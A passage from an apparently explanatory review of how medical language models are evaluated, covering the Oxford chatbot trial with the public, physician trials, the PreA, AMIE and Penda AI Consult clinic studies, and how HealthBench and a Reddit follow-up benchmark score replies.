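MIRA's simulated patient has the same weakness, because its answers come from the doctor's finished account. One reviewer wrote that this turns history-taking into extracting information, whereas a clinician has to discover it under uncertainty. Ferber and colleagues reply that any extra clarity helped MIRA and the doctors equally, since both questioned the same simulated patient. But the comparison is fair only if doctors are no better than MIRA at getting facts from a confused or frightened person, which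 the study did not test. Even if the comparison is fair, the extra clarity could have raised the 88.9% figure.

The *Science* study largely avoids hindsight, because staff wrote the notes during the visit. But the notes contain judgments as well as facts. At admission, o1 could read the treating team's assessment and plan, which presumably often contained the right diagnosis. The physicians in the study could read these too, and one still missed the diagnosis in 30% of cases at that stage.

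Test results also reflect doctors' judgment. A scan report contains a radiologist's reading of the images, and 83% of the reports for appendicitis patients in the 2024 test directly described an enlarged or fluid-filled appendix. Records include results only for tests that a doctor chose to order. If a model requests a scan that the hospital never did, the reply is that none is available. A doctor who ordered that scan would have received a result, perhaps a normal one that ruled out the suspected diagnosis or an unexpected one that pointed to another.

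None of these studies tested a model on both a doctor's note and a recording of the conversation behind it, so the effect of the doctor's filtering has not been measured. How much it matters depends on the intended use. A model that offers a second opinion on a doctor's notes would normally receive filtered notes, so the results from Boston are directly relevant. They are less directly relevant to a chatbot that patients consult at home, because nobody has yet asked the questions, examined the patient or decided what to write down.

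## Randomized trials with the public and with doctors

When someone consults a chatbot at home, the outcome depends on what the person types, what the model replies and what the person then does. Tests on stored records cover only the reply, but trials with human users can cover all three. In a randomized trial, researchers assign participants by chance to use a language model or not. The groups are similar on average in age, education, patience and medical knowledge, so a clear difference in their results can be attributed to the assignment. Uncontrolled clinic studies cannot separate the model's effect from other differences between patients.

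Although these trials assign participants at random, most of them use unrealistic tasks, in which members of the public imagine that they are ill or doctors write plans for hypothetical patients.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what is wrong and where to go for care. The team, based mainly at Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant received £2.25 and completed up to two of ten scenarios.

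The scenarios covered everyday problems, such as a cold, hay fever and gallstones, and emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The texts also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best disposition for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key for conditions.

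Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named every condition they considered relevant. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses.

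The chatbot users named a relevant condition less often than the control group did. In each chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of responses included one. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of roughly 46%. The control group was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions.

The groups did not differ significantly on dispositions. Across all participants, 43.0% of choices were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. Even so, the GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions.

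Bean and colleagues write in their online summary that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing where to go for care. It also did not test unaided judgment, because most of the control group looked things up.

### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios with no user involved, 60 times per scenario.

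| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer contained one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right disposition | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

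On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone and in about 69% of conversations with users, a drop of about 26 percentage points. Users' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did. Command R+ illustrates how much this second drop matters, because it mentioned a relevant condition in conversation more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. These differences are small, however.

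Two features of the scoring probably exaggerate the losses. First, an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, which favored longer lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model answering alone could list many without penalty. Second, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract every condition from the chatbots' replies, so a condition that a chatbot had dismissed as unlikely presumably still counted as mentioned. Neither feature explains why the control group did better than the chatbot users, because both groups' answers were scored the same way.

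For dispositions, by contrast, most of the errors came from the models themselves. The models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases. Accuracy fell by about another 12 points when users took part, though for Llama 3 this further drop was not statistically significant. Even if users had followed the chatbot's advice perfectly, many patients would still have been sent to the wrong place.

### Incomplete messages and mixed advice

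To find out why conversations failed, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own initiative or because the model asked.

One participant with the gallstones scenario left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), the chatbot suggested indigestion. The newspaper also reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from user error. The transcripts show only that about half of the opening messages were incomplete. Some of the users who sent them gave more details later in the conversation.

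It is also debatable whether an incomplete message is the user's error. Doctors expect patients to leave things out, as the woman in the invented case does, so they ask questions. Bean and colleagues likewise write that chatbots for patients will need similar interviewing skills.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a chatbot first gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused its answer on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and then Australia's emergency line, although the participants were in the UK.

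Two people with the cinema scenario, in which the headache comes from bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency because the messages were very similar, but only the second person said the headache had come on suddenly, an important sign of a bleed. GPT-4o may have responded to that detail. Its advice to the first person was still dangerous, because those three symptoms together can also mean meningitis, which was on the scenario's answer key.

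Even with a complete message, users could not easily choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the answer key. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were on the key, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. This is unsurprising, since someone who could tell which suggestions fitted would have needed a chatbot less. Two users seem to have judged the advice by its manner, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

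Some users did catch errors. In a kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 misread the symptoms, and the user steered it back to the right conclusion.

Bean and colleagues did not randomize the quality of users' messages, and people who write fuller messages may also be better at judging the reply. The trial therefore cannot show how many of the lost points better messages would have recovered.

### Matched exam questions and simulated users

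The researchers also tested whether cheaper methods would have predicted the trial's results. They picked 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions from the scenarios' answer keys and compared each model's score on them with its users' results, making one comparison for each pairing of model and scenario. The MedQA score was higher than the users' accuracy on conditions in all 30 comparisons and on dispositions in 26. In several comparisons, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

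MedQA scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results across scenarios. This finding is less secure because only 6 of the questions concerned tinnitus and 10 concerned bleeding around the brain. A single question could therefore move those scores by 10 points or more, and that much noise can hide a modest correlation. Three models are also too few to show whether a model with a higher MedQA score makes a better assistant overall.

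For the second check, GPT-4o played the participant. It wrote short messages in everyday language, following instructions adapted from those of CRAFT-MD's patient agent. It consulted the same three chatbots in 300 conversations and then answered the same two questions.

The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right disposition in 57.3%, both well above the rates for human users. Their results also varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right disposition either in all ten runs or in none, whereas some human users got a given scenario right and others got it wrong.

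The simulation poorly predicted which scenarios would be hard for people. In a regression of human scores on simulated scores, a slope of 1 would mean that humans scored 10 points higher on a scenario when simulated users did, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. For dispositions, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. A developer using the simulation to find the most dangerous scenarios would have learned little about dispositions and nothing about conditions.

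The simulated users scored 60.7% on conditions, 34 points below the models alone, which complicates the explanation for the humans' poor results. More than half of the drop seen with human users also occurred when no human took part. Simulated users do not get bored or distrust computers, so short messages in everyday language and short final lists may account for much of the drop.

### Old models, role play and free search

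The trial is usually criticized for using models from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that their users would necessarily do better. Newer models would probably help most with dispositions, where the old ones were weak even without users. The six newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested chose the right urgency for about 80% of their vignettes, although those were different cases with four urgency levels instead of five. The old models already scored 95% on conditions without users, so a newer model could help there only by asking better questions or explaining its suggestions more clearly, both of which current models may do.

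As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with current models. The closest is a much larger Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. It enrolled 6,360 people, who each read one of 48 vignettes, made a first guess and then revised it using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The first guess is a useful addition because it lets researchers count how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after using a tool. The trial is complete, but the registry entry gives no results.

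The trial has not yet reported results. The researchers exclude people who finish too quickly, and the minimum is 180 seconds in the search group but 360 in the DeepSeek group, perhaps because a chatbot conversation takes longer. If the higher limit removes more careless people from the DeepSeek group, the groups will no longer be comparable, and DeepSeek will look better than it should.

A trial in Lahore, described in Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is designed to prevent both kinds of loss. The planned sample is 220 people, all of whom can use GPT-4o. In one group, the model works as usual. In the other, it must ask about the patient's history before suggesting anything, then give its answer in a fixed layout with possible conditions, the likelihood of each and a recommended level of care. Because both changes are made in the same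 group, the trial cannot show which one helps. Recruitment began in July 2026, and the trial is due to finish a year later, about three years after GPT-4o's release.

The objection that participants were role-playing is harder to answer. They had every relevant fact on the screen, which no real patient has, but a person with gallstones knows where it hurts without rereading a scenario. Someone in severe pain may write a longer message than a participant paid £2.25, or may be too frightened to write a clear one. These effects apply to both the chatbot and control groups, so randomization partly protects the comparison between them. But low motivation may hurt chatbot users more, because they have to type in their symptoms, whereas an NHS page lists symptoms for the reader to recognize.

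The control group was free to search, so the trial did not compare using a chatbot with having no help at all. For a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot, search is the more useful comparison, because many people would otherwise use it. That comparison is becoming harder to reproduce. AI summaries above search results were uncommon when the trial ran, but the Lahore team has to disable them with a browser extension.

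The number of scenarios limits the trial more than the number of participants does. With 600 responses per group, the control group's lead on these ten scenarios is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten scenarios cannot represent everything that people ask about. All ten concerned common conditions, which participants might recognize without help. A chatbot might help more with a rare disease that people would not think to search for.

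### Doctors with access to a model

Doctors know better than the public which facts a model needs and how to judge its suggestions, so they should benefit more from using one. The first well-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), still found little benefit. In it, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half with GPT-4 and their usual reference sources and half with only the usual sources.

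Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on the same cases.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial tested none of these explanations. The scoring may also have favored the model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians had an hour for up to six cases and earned points for each diagnosis and for listing the evidence for and against it. A doctor in a hurry may leave out evidence they know, while a model writes out such lists in full every time.

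A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases with open-ended questions about what to do next. This time, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra time rather than the advice, although the model may have prompted them to think for longer.

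The largest benefit came in a trial with students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, published in March 2026. Students who could use a language model put the correct disease first in 77.5% of their answers, compared with 32.4% for students who could not. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model named the disease, while none of the 34 students without one did.

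The students had more to gain than experienced doctors, because they were less likely to know the answer already. They were also better able than the public in the Oxford trial to recognize which findings mattered, describe them in medical terms and judge whether a suggested disease fitted. A model may help users most when they are less accurate than it is but know enough medicine to use it well. No trial has tested this directly by giving the same cases and the same model to doctors, students and the public.

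*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study of 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. They made 736 paired decisions, and the invitation did not tell them that the model's answer or its citations were wrong on some questions. Access to the model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong.

Those two findings are compatible. Suppose a doctor answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and always switches to the advice of a model that answers 86 correctly. The doctor's score rises by 11, but some answers that were right may become wrong. An average score doesn't show those cases, and they matter more if the model's mistakes are more dangerous than the doctor's. Researchers need to count separately how often advice corrects a doctor and how often it misleads one.

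Doctors' growing use of AI creates the same problem for control groups as AI summaries do in trials with the public. The updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) includes a trial from April 2026 that addresses this with three conditions. Each of 101 attending physicians completed two cases with search and reference works but no AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial medical AI products. The third condition is closest to how doctors now work. Because the same doctors worked in all three conditions, a few unusually good ones could not make one condition look better.

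### PreA in two Chinese hospitals

Trials in working clinics use real patients instead of imagined ones. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with people waiting to see a specialist at two hospitals in western China. Many patients there go to a hospital without a referral, so the specialist starts with no history.

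PreA asked patients about their symptoms and past illnesses, then wrote the specialist a report containing a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model than the GPT-4o used in the Oxford trial. The researchers randomly assigned people to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go to the specialist without it. The analysis included 2,069 people, about a fifth of them relatives or other carers, and 111 specialists.

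Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average after patients used the PreA chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7%. Staff help made no significant difference, which suggests that most patients could manage the chatbot themselves. Specialists took about 15 seconds to read the report, compared with 4 seconds for the control group's report, so the net saving was a little over a minute. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot beforehand.

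Patients who used PreA also rated communication with the specialist as easier than patients who did not (3.99 versus 3.44 on a five-point scale). This is encouraging because a shorter visit could have felt rushed. But patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, and some may have given higher ratings because they had received something extra. Specialists rated PreA's reports at 3.69 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the control reports. The control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any account of the symptoms would have scored higher.

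The trial provides less evidence about medical quality. The researchers compared doctors' notes from the PreA and control groups and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They interpret this as a sign that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it also means that the trial found no sign of better decisions. The notes were a weak measure of either effect, because doctors had written nothing for roughly a quarter to a third of the items that the researchers compared with PreA's reports. Of the 72 doctors who called PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features, so some influence may have gone unrecorded.

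Participating doctors saw 28.5 patients per shift, while similar doctors outside the trial saw 24.8. This comparison was not randomized, and doctors who agree to try a new tool may work faster even without it.

PreA produced benefits with a weaker model than GPT-4o, probably because of how it fitted into the visit. The chatbot chose the questions and a specialist then interpreted the report, so patients did not have to guess which facts mattered or choose among possible diagnoses. The Oxford participants lost most of the right answers at those two steps. However, the trials measured different outcomes, and PreA's shorter consultations do not show that it would have performed better on the Oxford scenarios.

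It is also unclear whether the time saving would carry over to other health systems. A visit of four and a half minutes leaves little time to take a history, so a prepared report may help more in such a visit than in one that lasts fifteen minutes.

### Trials with people's own symptoms

In the PreA trial, the same specialists saw patients from all three groups. If reading the chatbot's reports changed how a specialist questioned everyone, the control patients would have been affected too, and the trial would have underestimated or overestimated the chatbot's effect. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a hospital experiment designed to detect this. The researchers randomized 179 doctors so that about two-thirds could receive patients with chatbot access and the rest could not. They then randomized chatbot access across 12,498 online appointments with the first group of doctors, while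 the second group had 6,435 appointments. Comparing patients without access across the two groups of doctors shows whether the chatbot affected them too.

In January, Chitla, Cui and Li (2026) registered a field experiment in China, *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, that will look more closely at doctors' behavior. Patients answer questions on a tablet, the AI drafts the record, and the doctor can accept, change or ignore the draft. The planned outcomes include visit length and whether the drafts distort doctors' decisions.

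Other researchers recruit people through health apps. *SymptomAI* (2026) enrolled 40,000 Fitbit users, who discussed their own symptoms with an AI agent and received a list of possible causes. They were not paid, so they had little reason to take part unless they wanted the information. This avoids the main weakness of role play, but it means the correct diagnosis is not known in advance. The researchers asked participants what diagnosis they had received, and asked again two weeks later if they had not yet seen a doctor. These reports can be missing or wrong, because some people never see a doctor, some misremember what they heard, and some doctors are wrong. A doctor may also be influenced by a patient who arrives with the AI's list.

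Trials that use participants' real symptoms also face ethical limits on who can take part. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) recruited users of Google's health app and excluded anyone who was pregnant or had a sexually transmitted infection or a known mental health disorder. These exclusions protect participants and their privacy, but they also leave out people who might find it easiest to confide in a chatbot and whom bad advice could particularly harm.

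The main analysis in that study includes only people who had at least one substantive health conversation with their assigned agent. This is a reasonable way to measure how the agents perform when people use them. But if one agent puts more people off at the start, its results exclude them, and the remaining groups may differ in ways that randomization was meant to prevent. The Oxford trial had a milder version of this problem. It replaced 98 participants whose chatbot failed to respond, all of them in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups, so its results apply to cases where the software works. Another 101 people dropped out after being assigned to a group, in similar numbers across the four groups.

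Scenario-based trials can measure accuracy because doctors agree on the right answer in advance, but they end when the participant says which service they would use. A real patient still has to get an appointment, arrange time off work or persuade a relative that the problem is serious. Trials with real patients can follow those steps, although PreA's main outcomes were the length of the visit and how people rated it. To show that a chatbot improves health, a trial would need to follow patients long enough to count missed diagnoses, delayed treatment and unnecessary visits. Serious harm is rare among people with everyday symptoms, so such a trial would need far more participants than the 2,069 in the PreA analysis.

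## Questions from real users and early use in clinics

A person with a real medical problem decides what to mention, how to phrase it and whether to ask again. Some researchers collect questions that such people have asked and grade models' answers to them. Others put a model into a working clinic and record what patients and staff do with it. Grading answers is easier on a large scale, but it cannot show whether an answer helped anyone.

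### Follow-up questions on a medical forum

On r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum, anyone can describe a medical problem and receive replies from health professionals whose credentials the moderators have checked. *THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) collected 2,437 threads from 2015 to 2023. In each thread, the original poster asked at least two follow-up questions and a verified professional answered every question. The threads contain 8,204 answered questions.

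They tested five models on 238 of the threads. Each model answered the patient's opening post, then received the patient's actual follow-up and answered again with the whole conversation as context.

GPT-4o graded each answer against the doctor's. A fully correct answer, worth 1 point, had to match the doctor's core explanation, next steps and level of urgency, include every warning the doctor gave, and contain no factual errors. A relevant answer with one fault, such as a missing warning, received half a point. An answer received no points if it did not address the question, contained a harmful error or was dangerously wrong about urgency. The table gives average scores out of 100.

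| Model | Opening question | First follow-up | Second follow-up | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 16.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 7.0 |

The models' own earlier mistakes might have lowered their scores on the follow-ups. To test this, Munnangi and Savage replaced each model's earlier answers with the doctor's and asked the follow-ups again. Claude Haiku gained 3.6 points on the second follow-up, but GPT-4o and Llama each lost between 4 and 5 points, and GPT-5 lost 9. The researchers conclude that most of the original drop comes from harder questions.

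"Harder" may partly mean that the doctor's reply is less predictable. Some patients write little more than "That makes sense", and the doctor adds a warning in reply. A model that replies politely but omits that warning loses at least half the credit, although nobody asked for the warning.

The researchers also report that errors compound. After a wrong answer, GPT-5's next answer was wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a correct one. But some threads are difficult from start to finish, which would produce the same pattern. The test with the doctors' answers also shows little sign that one bad answer makes the next one worse.

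Across all 948 questions, GPT-5 was fully correct on 41.2%, partly correct on 47.5% and wrong on 11.3%. GPT-5 scored much higher on MedQA (95.84%), where it only had to pick the right option. To be fully correct on a forum question, its answer had to agree on several points with the reply of one doctor, who had not examined the patient and wrote 62 words on average. Another doctor would often have failed to match that reply too, but the researchers did not test this. They also have not yet checked GPT-4o's grades against physicians' ratings. The share of wrong answers is probably more informative, because an answer needs a serious fault to score zero. That share roughly tripled between the opening question and the second follow-up.

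Of the 9,741 threads with enough follow-ups, the researchers kept only the quarter in which a professional answered everything. Doctors may be more likely to stop replying when a case is confusing, so the sample may underrepresent confusing cases. The posts are public and predate the models, so the models may have been trained on them, which could have raised the scores.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

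HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations written to resemble real requests from patients and health workers. Language models generated many of them from scenarios physicians proposed, and others came from physicians trying to make chatbots fail. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the reply.

Instead of a single right answer, each conversation has a rubric, a list of criteria for a good reply. A group of 262 physicians wrote these lists. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, list what the criteria cover: accuracy, completeness, clarity, awareness of context, communication and following instructions. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Another language model decides which criteria the reply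 meets, and the score is

points earned / total of all positive points.

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. The message from the invented woman with headache, jaw pain and a troublesome eye might have a rubric like this one.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges her to get care today | 10 | No | Yes |
| Asks what has happened to her sight | 7 | Yes | No |
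| Warns against more ibuprofen because of her old ulcer | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes | No |
| Recommends a stronger painkiller without further questions | −8 | No | No |

Both replies earn 15 of the 25 positive points, or 60%, even though Reply B could save her sight and Reply A might leave her waiting for the dentist. In a real conversation, Reply A's question could lead to the right advice one message later, but HealthBench ends after a single reply. If Reply A had also recommended a stronger painkiller, it would have scored 7 out of 25, or 28%.

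OpenAI's o3 scored 60% when the benchmark came out, meaning that its replies earned on average about 60% of the available points. The score does not measure what share of the replies were correct or dangerous. A reply can lose points by omitting details the patient does not need, and a longer reply has more chances to earn points.

### Exam questions, HealthBench and clinicians' queries compared

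A comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 tested each of five AI systems on 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench conversations and 100 queries from practising clinicians. Twelve clinicians judged the answers to the queries without knowing which system had written them. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, three of the systems were general models and two were tools built for clinical use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The scores below come from eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

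| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Above 89.6% | 88.0% | Ahead of both tools |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | Ahead of both tools |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | Ahead of both tools |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | Behind all three models |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | Behind all three models |

The general models beat the clinical tools on all three kinds of input, with Gemini first on the exam questions and GPT first on HealthBench. GPT's 88% is far above o3's 60%, though a different sample of conversations or a different grading method could explain part of the difference.

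The best general model led OpenEvidence by 7.8 points on MedQA and by 25.4 on HealthBench. The wider gap on HealthBench does not show that realistic input caused the clinical tools more trouble, because rubric points and correct exam answers are different units. MedQA is also saturated, which keeps the gaps on it small. Some HealthBench conversations involve members of the public, so the clinical tools, which are for professionals, may have lost points for not explaining things that a doctor already knows. GPT's first place on HealthBench also needs some caution, since OpenAI wrote the benchmark and may train its models toward the same qualities.

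The clinicians' queries are the fairest input for the clinical tools, which are built to answer such queries. The general models did better on these too, so the design of HealthBench cannot explain the whole result. But 100 queries is a small sample, and the judges rated only the text of the answers, so they could not see whether an answer led to a better decision.

In a news article for the publisher JMIR, Simon Spichak reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice and that about 40% use OpenEvidence, according to the company. He says there are few independent evaluations of these tools and little data on whether they improve patients' health.

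### AMIE with patients at a Boston clinic

AMIE succeeded with actors in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* and later studies. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tried the system with real patients at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where MIMIC-IV and the 76 emergency cases came from. Google's parent company paid for the study.

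Between April and November 2025, 100 people with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician who was due to see them received the transcript and a summary. Two patients missed their appointments, so the analysis covers 98.

A physician supervised every chat live through screen sharing and had to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the advice might cause harm, or if the patient asked. No supervisor stopped any of the 100 chats, but that result is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. Supervisors did add something three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

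After each chat, the supervisor also went over it with the patient and corrected any errors. The safety result therefore applies to AMIE with a physician supervising, which is not how people use a chatbot at home. The patients knew someone was watching, which may have changed what they wrote.

The study also left out many patients who would be hardest for a chatbot. Triage staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. Only about 7% of the 1,452 urgent visits scheduled in that period led to a completed chat.

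Even so, two people got through the screening because their records gave the wrong reason for the visit. During their chats with AMIE, one turned out to have a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern, and both had to leave the study. Test cases rarely include this problem, because the person who writes a case also decides what it is about.

Eight weeks after the visits, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patients' records and agreed on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75%, and in its full list of up to seven in 90%. The 56% is far below the 91% from the video study with actors, but that study used a different version of AMIE and different cases, so the difference does not measure the effect of real patients. Many everyday complaints also clear up before anyone establishes the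 cause.

For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. Those diagnoses usually rested on the judgment of a clinician who may already have read AMIE's suggestions. Clinicians who had seen the transcript or summary said in 57% of surveys that the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers used to measure its accuracy. AMIE was somewhat less accurate for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

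Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians' own, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could examine the patient and read both the health record and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. The blinding was imperfect, because the raters offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases and about 70% of those guesses were right. With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference does not show that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good.

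The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved the visits, but it revealed practical problems that a test with actors would miss. Of the 114 people who began, 12 did not finish because of technical failures or departures from the protocol. In 16 of 60 surveys, the clinician had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or was honest. Actors had given AMIE higher ratings for trust.

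### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a one-year internship, treat most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends a clinical officer's notes to GPT-4o at several points during a visit. A green mark means the model flagged no problems. A yellow mark comes with advice the officer may ignore, and a red mark opens a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

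Early in 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

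The panel could judge only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult encourages them to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note can make the same care look better. Consistent with this, the largest reduction (32%) was in history-taking errors, where the panel could not distinguish questions that clinicians hadn't asked from those they hadn't recorded. The panel also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions, and longer notes are a less convincing explanation for that drop. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance.

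Live use exposed problems that earlier testing had missed. When many clinicians used AI Consult at once, its replies came too late to be useful. Penda staff discovered this by watching clinicians at work, and changes to the software brought the average delay below three seconds.

At the start, clinicians also ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red warning still in place, about the same rate as in the comparison group, where the software recorded warnings without showing them. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, which was not a significant difference, and 13% lower in the main period. The coaching probably explains part of this improvement, along with the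 faster software and better-adjusted warnings. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so its benchmark score could not have predicted the change.

Two deaths illustrate the same point. In the group using AI Consult, the tool issued several red warnings about an infant with low oxygen and recommended giving oxygen. Warnings did not yet appear reliably on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw these. In the comparison group, the software recorded warnings about a young adult with chest pain but, by design, did not show them to the clinician. The model would probably have received credit on a benchmark in both cases.

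Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those it reached, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and data were missing for about 60% of patients. Patients' behavior can also be a misleading sign of quality. Those who had received medicines the panel judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Some may have been satisfied because they got the drug they wanted.

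### The Penda trial and patient outcomes

A later randomized trial largely solved the problem of missing outcomes, losing track of only about 1% of its 9,691 patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

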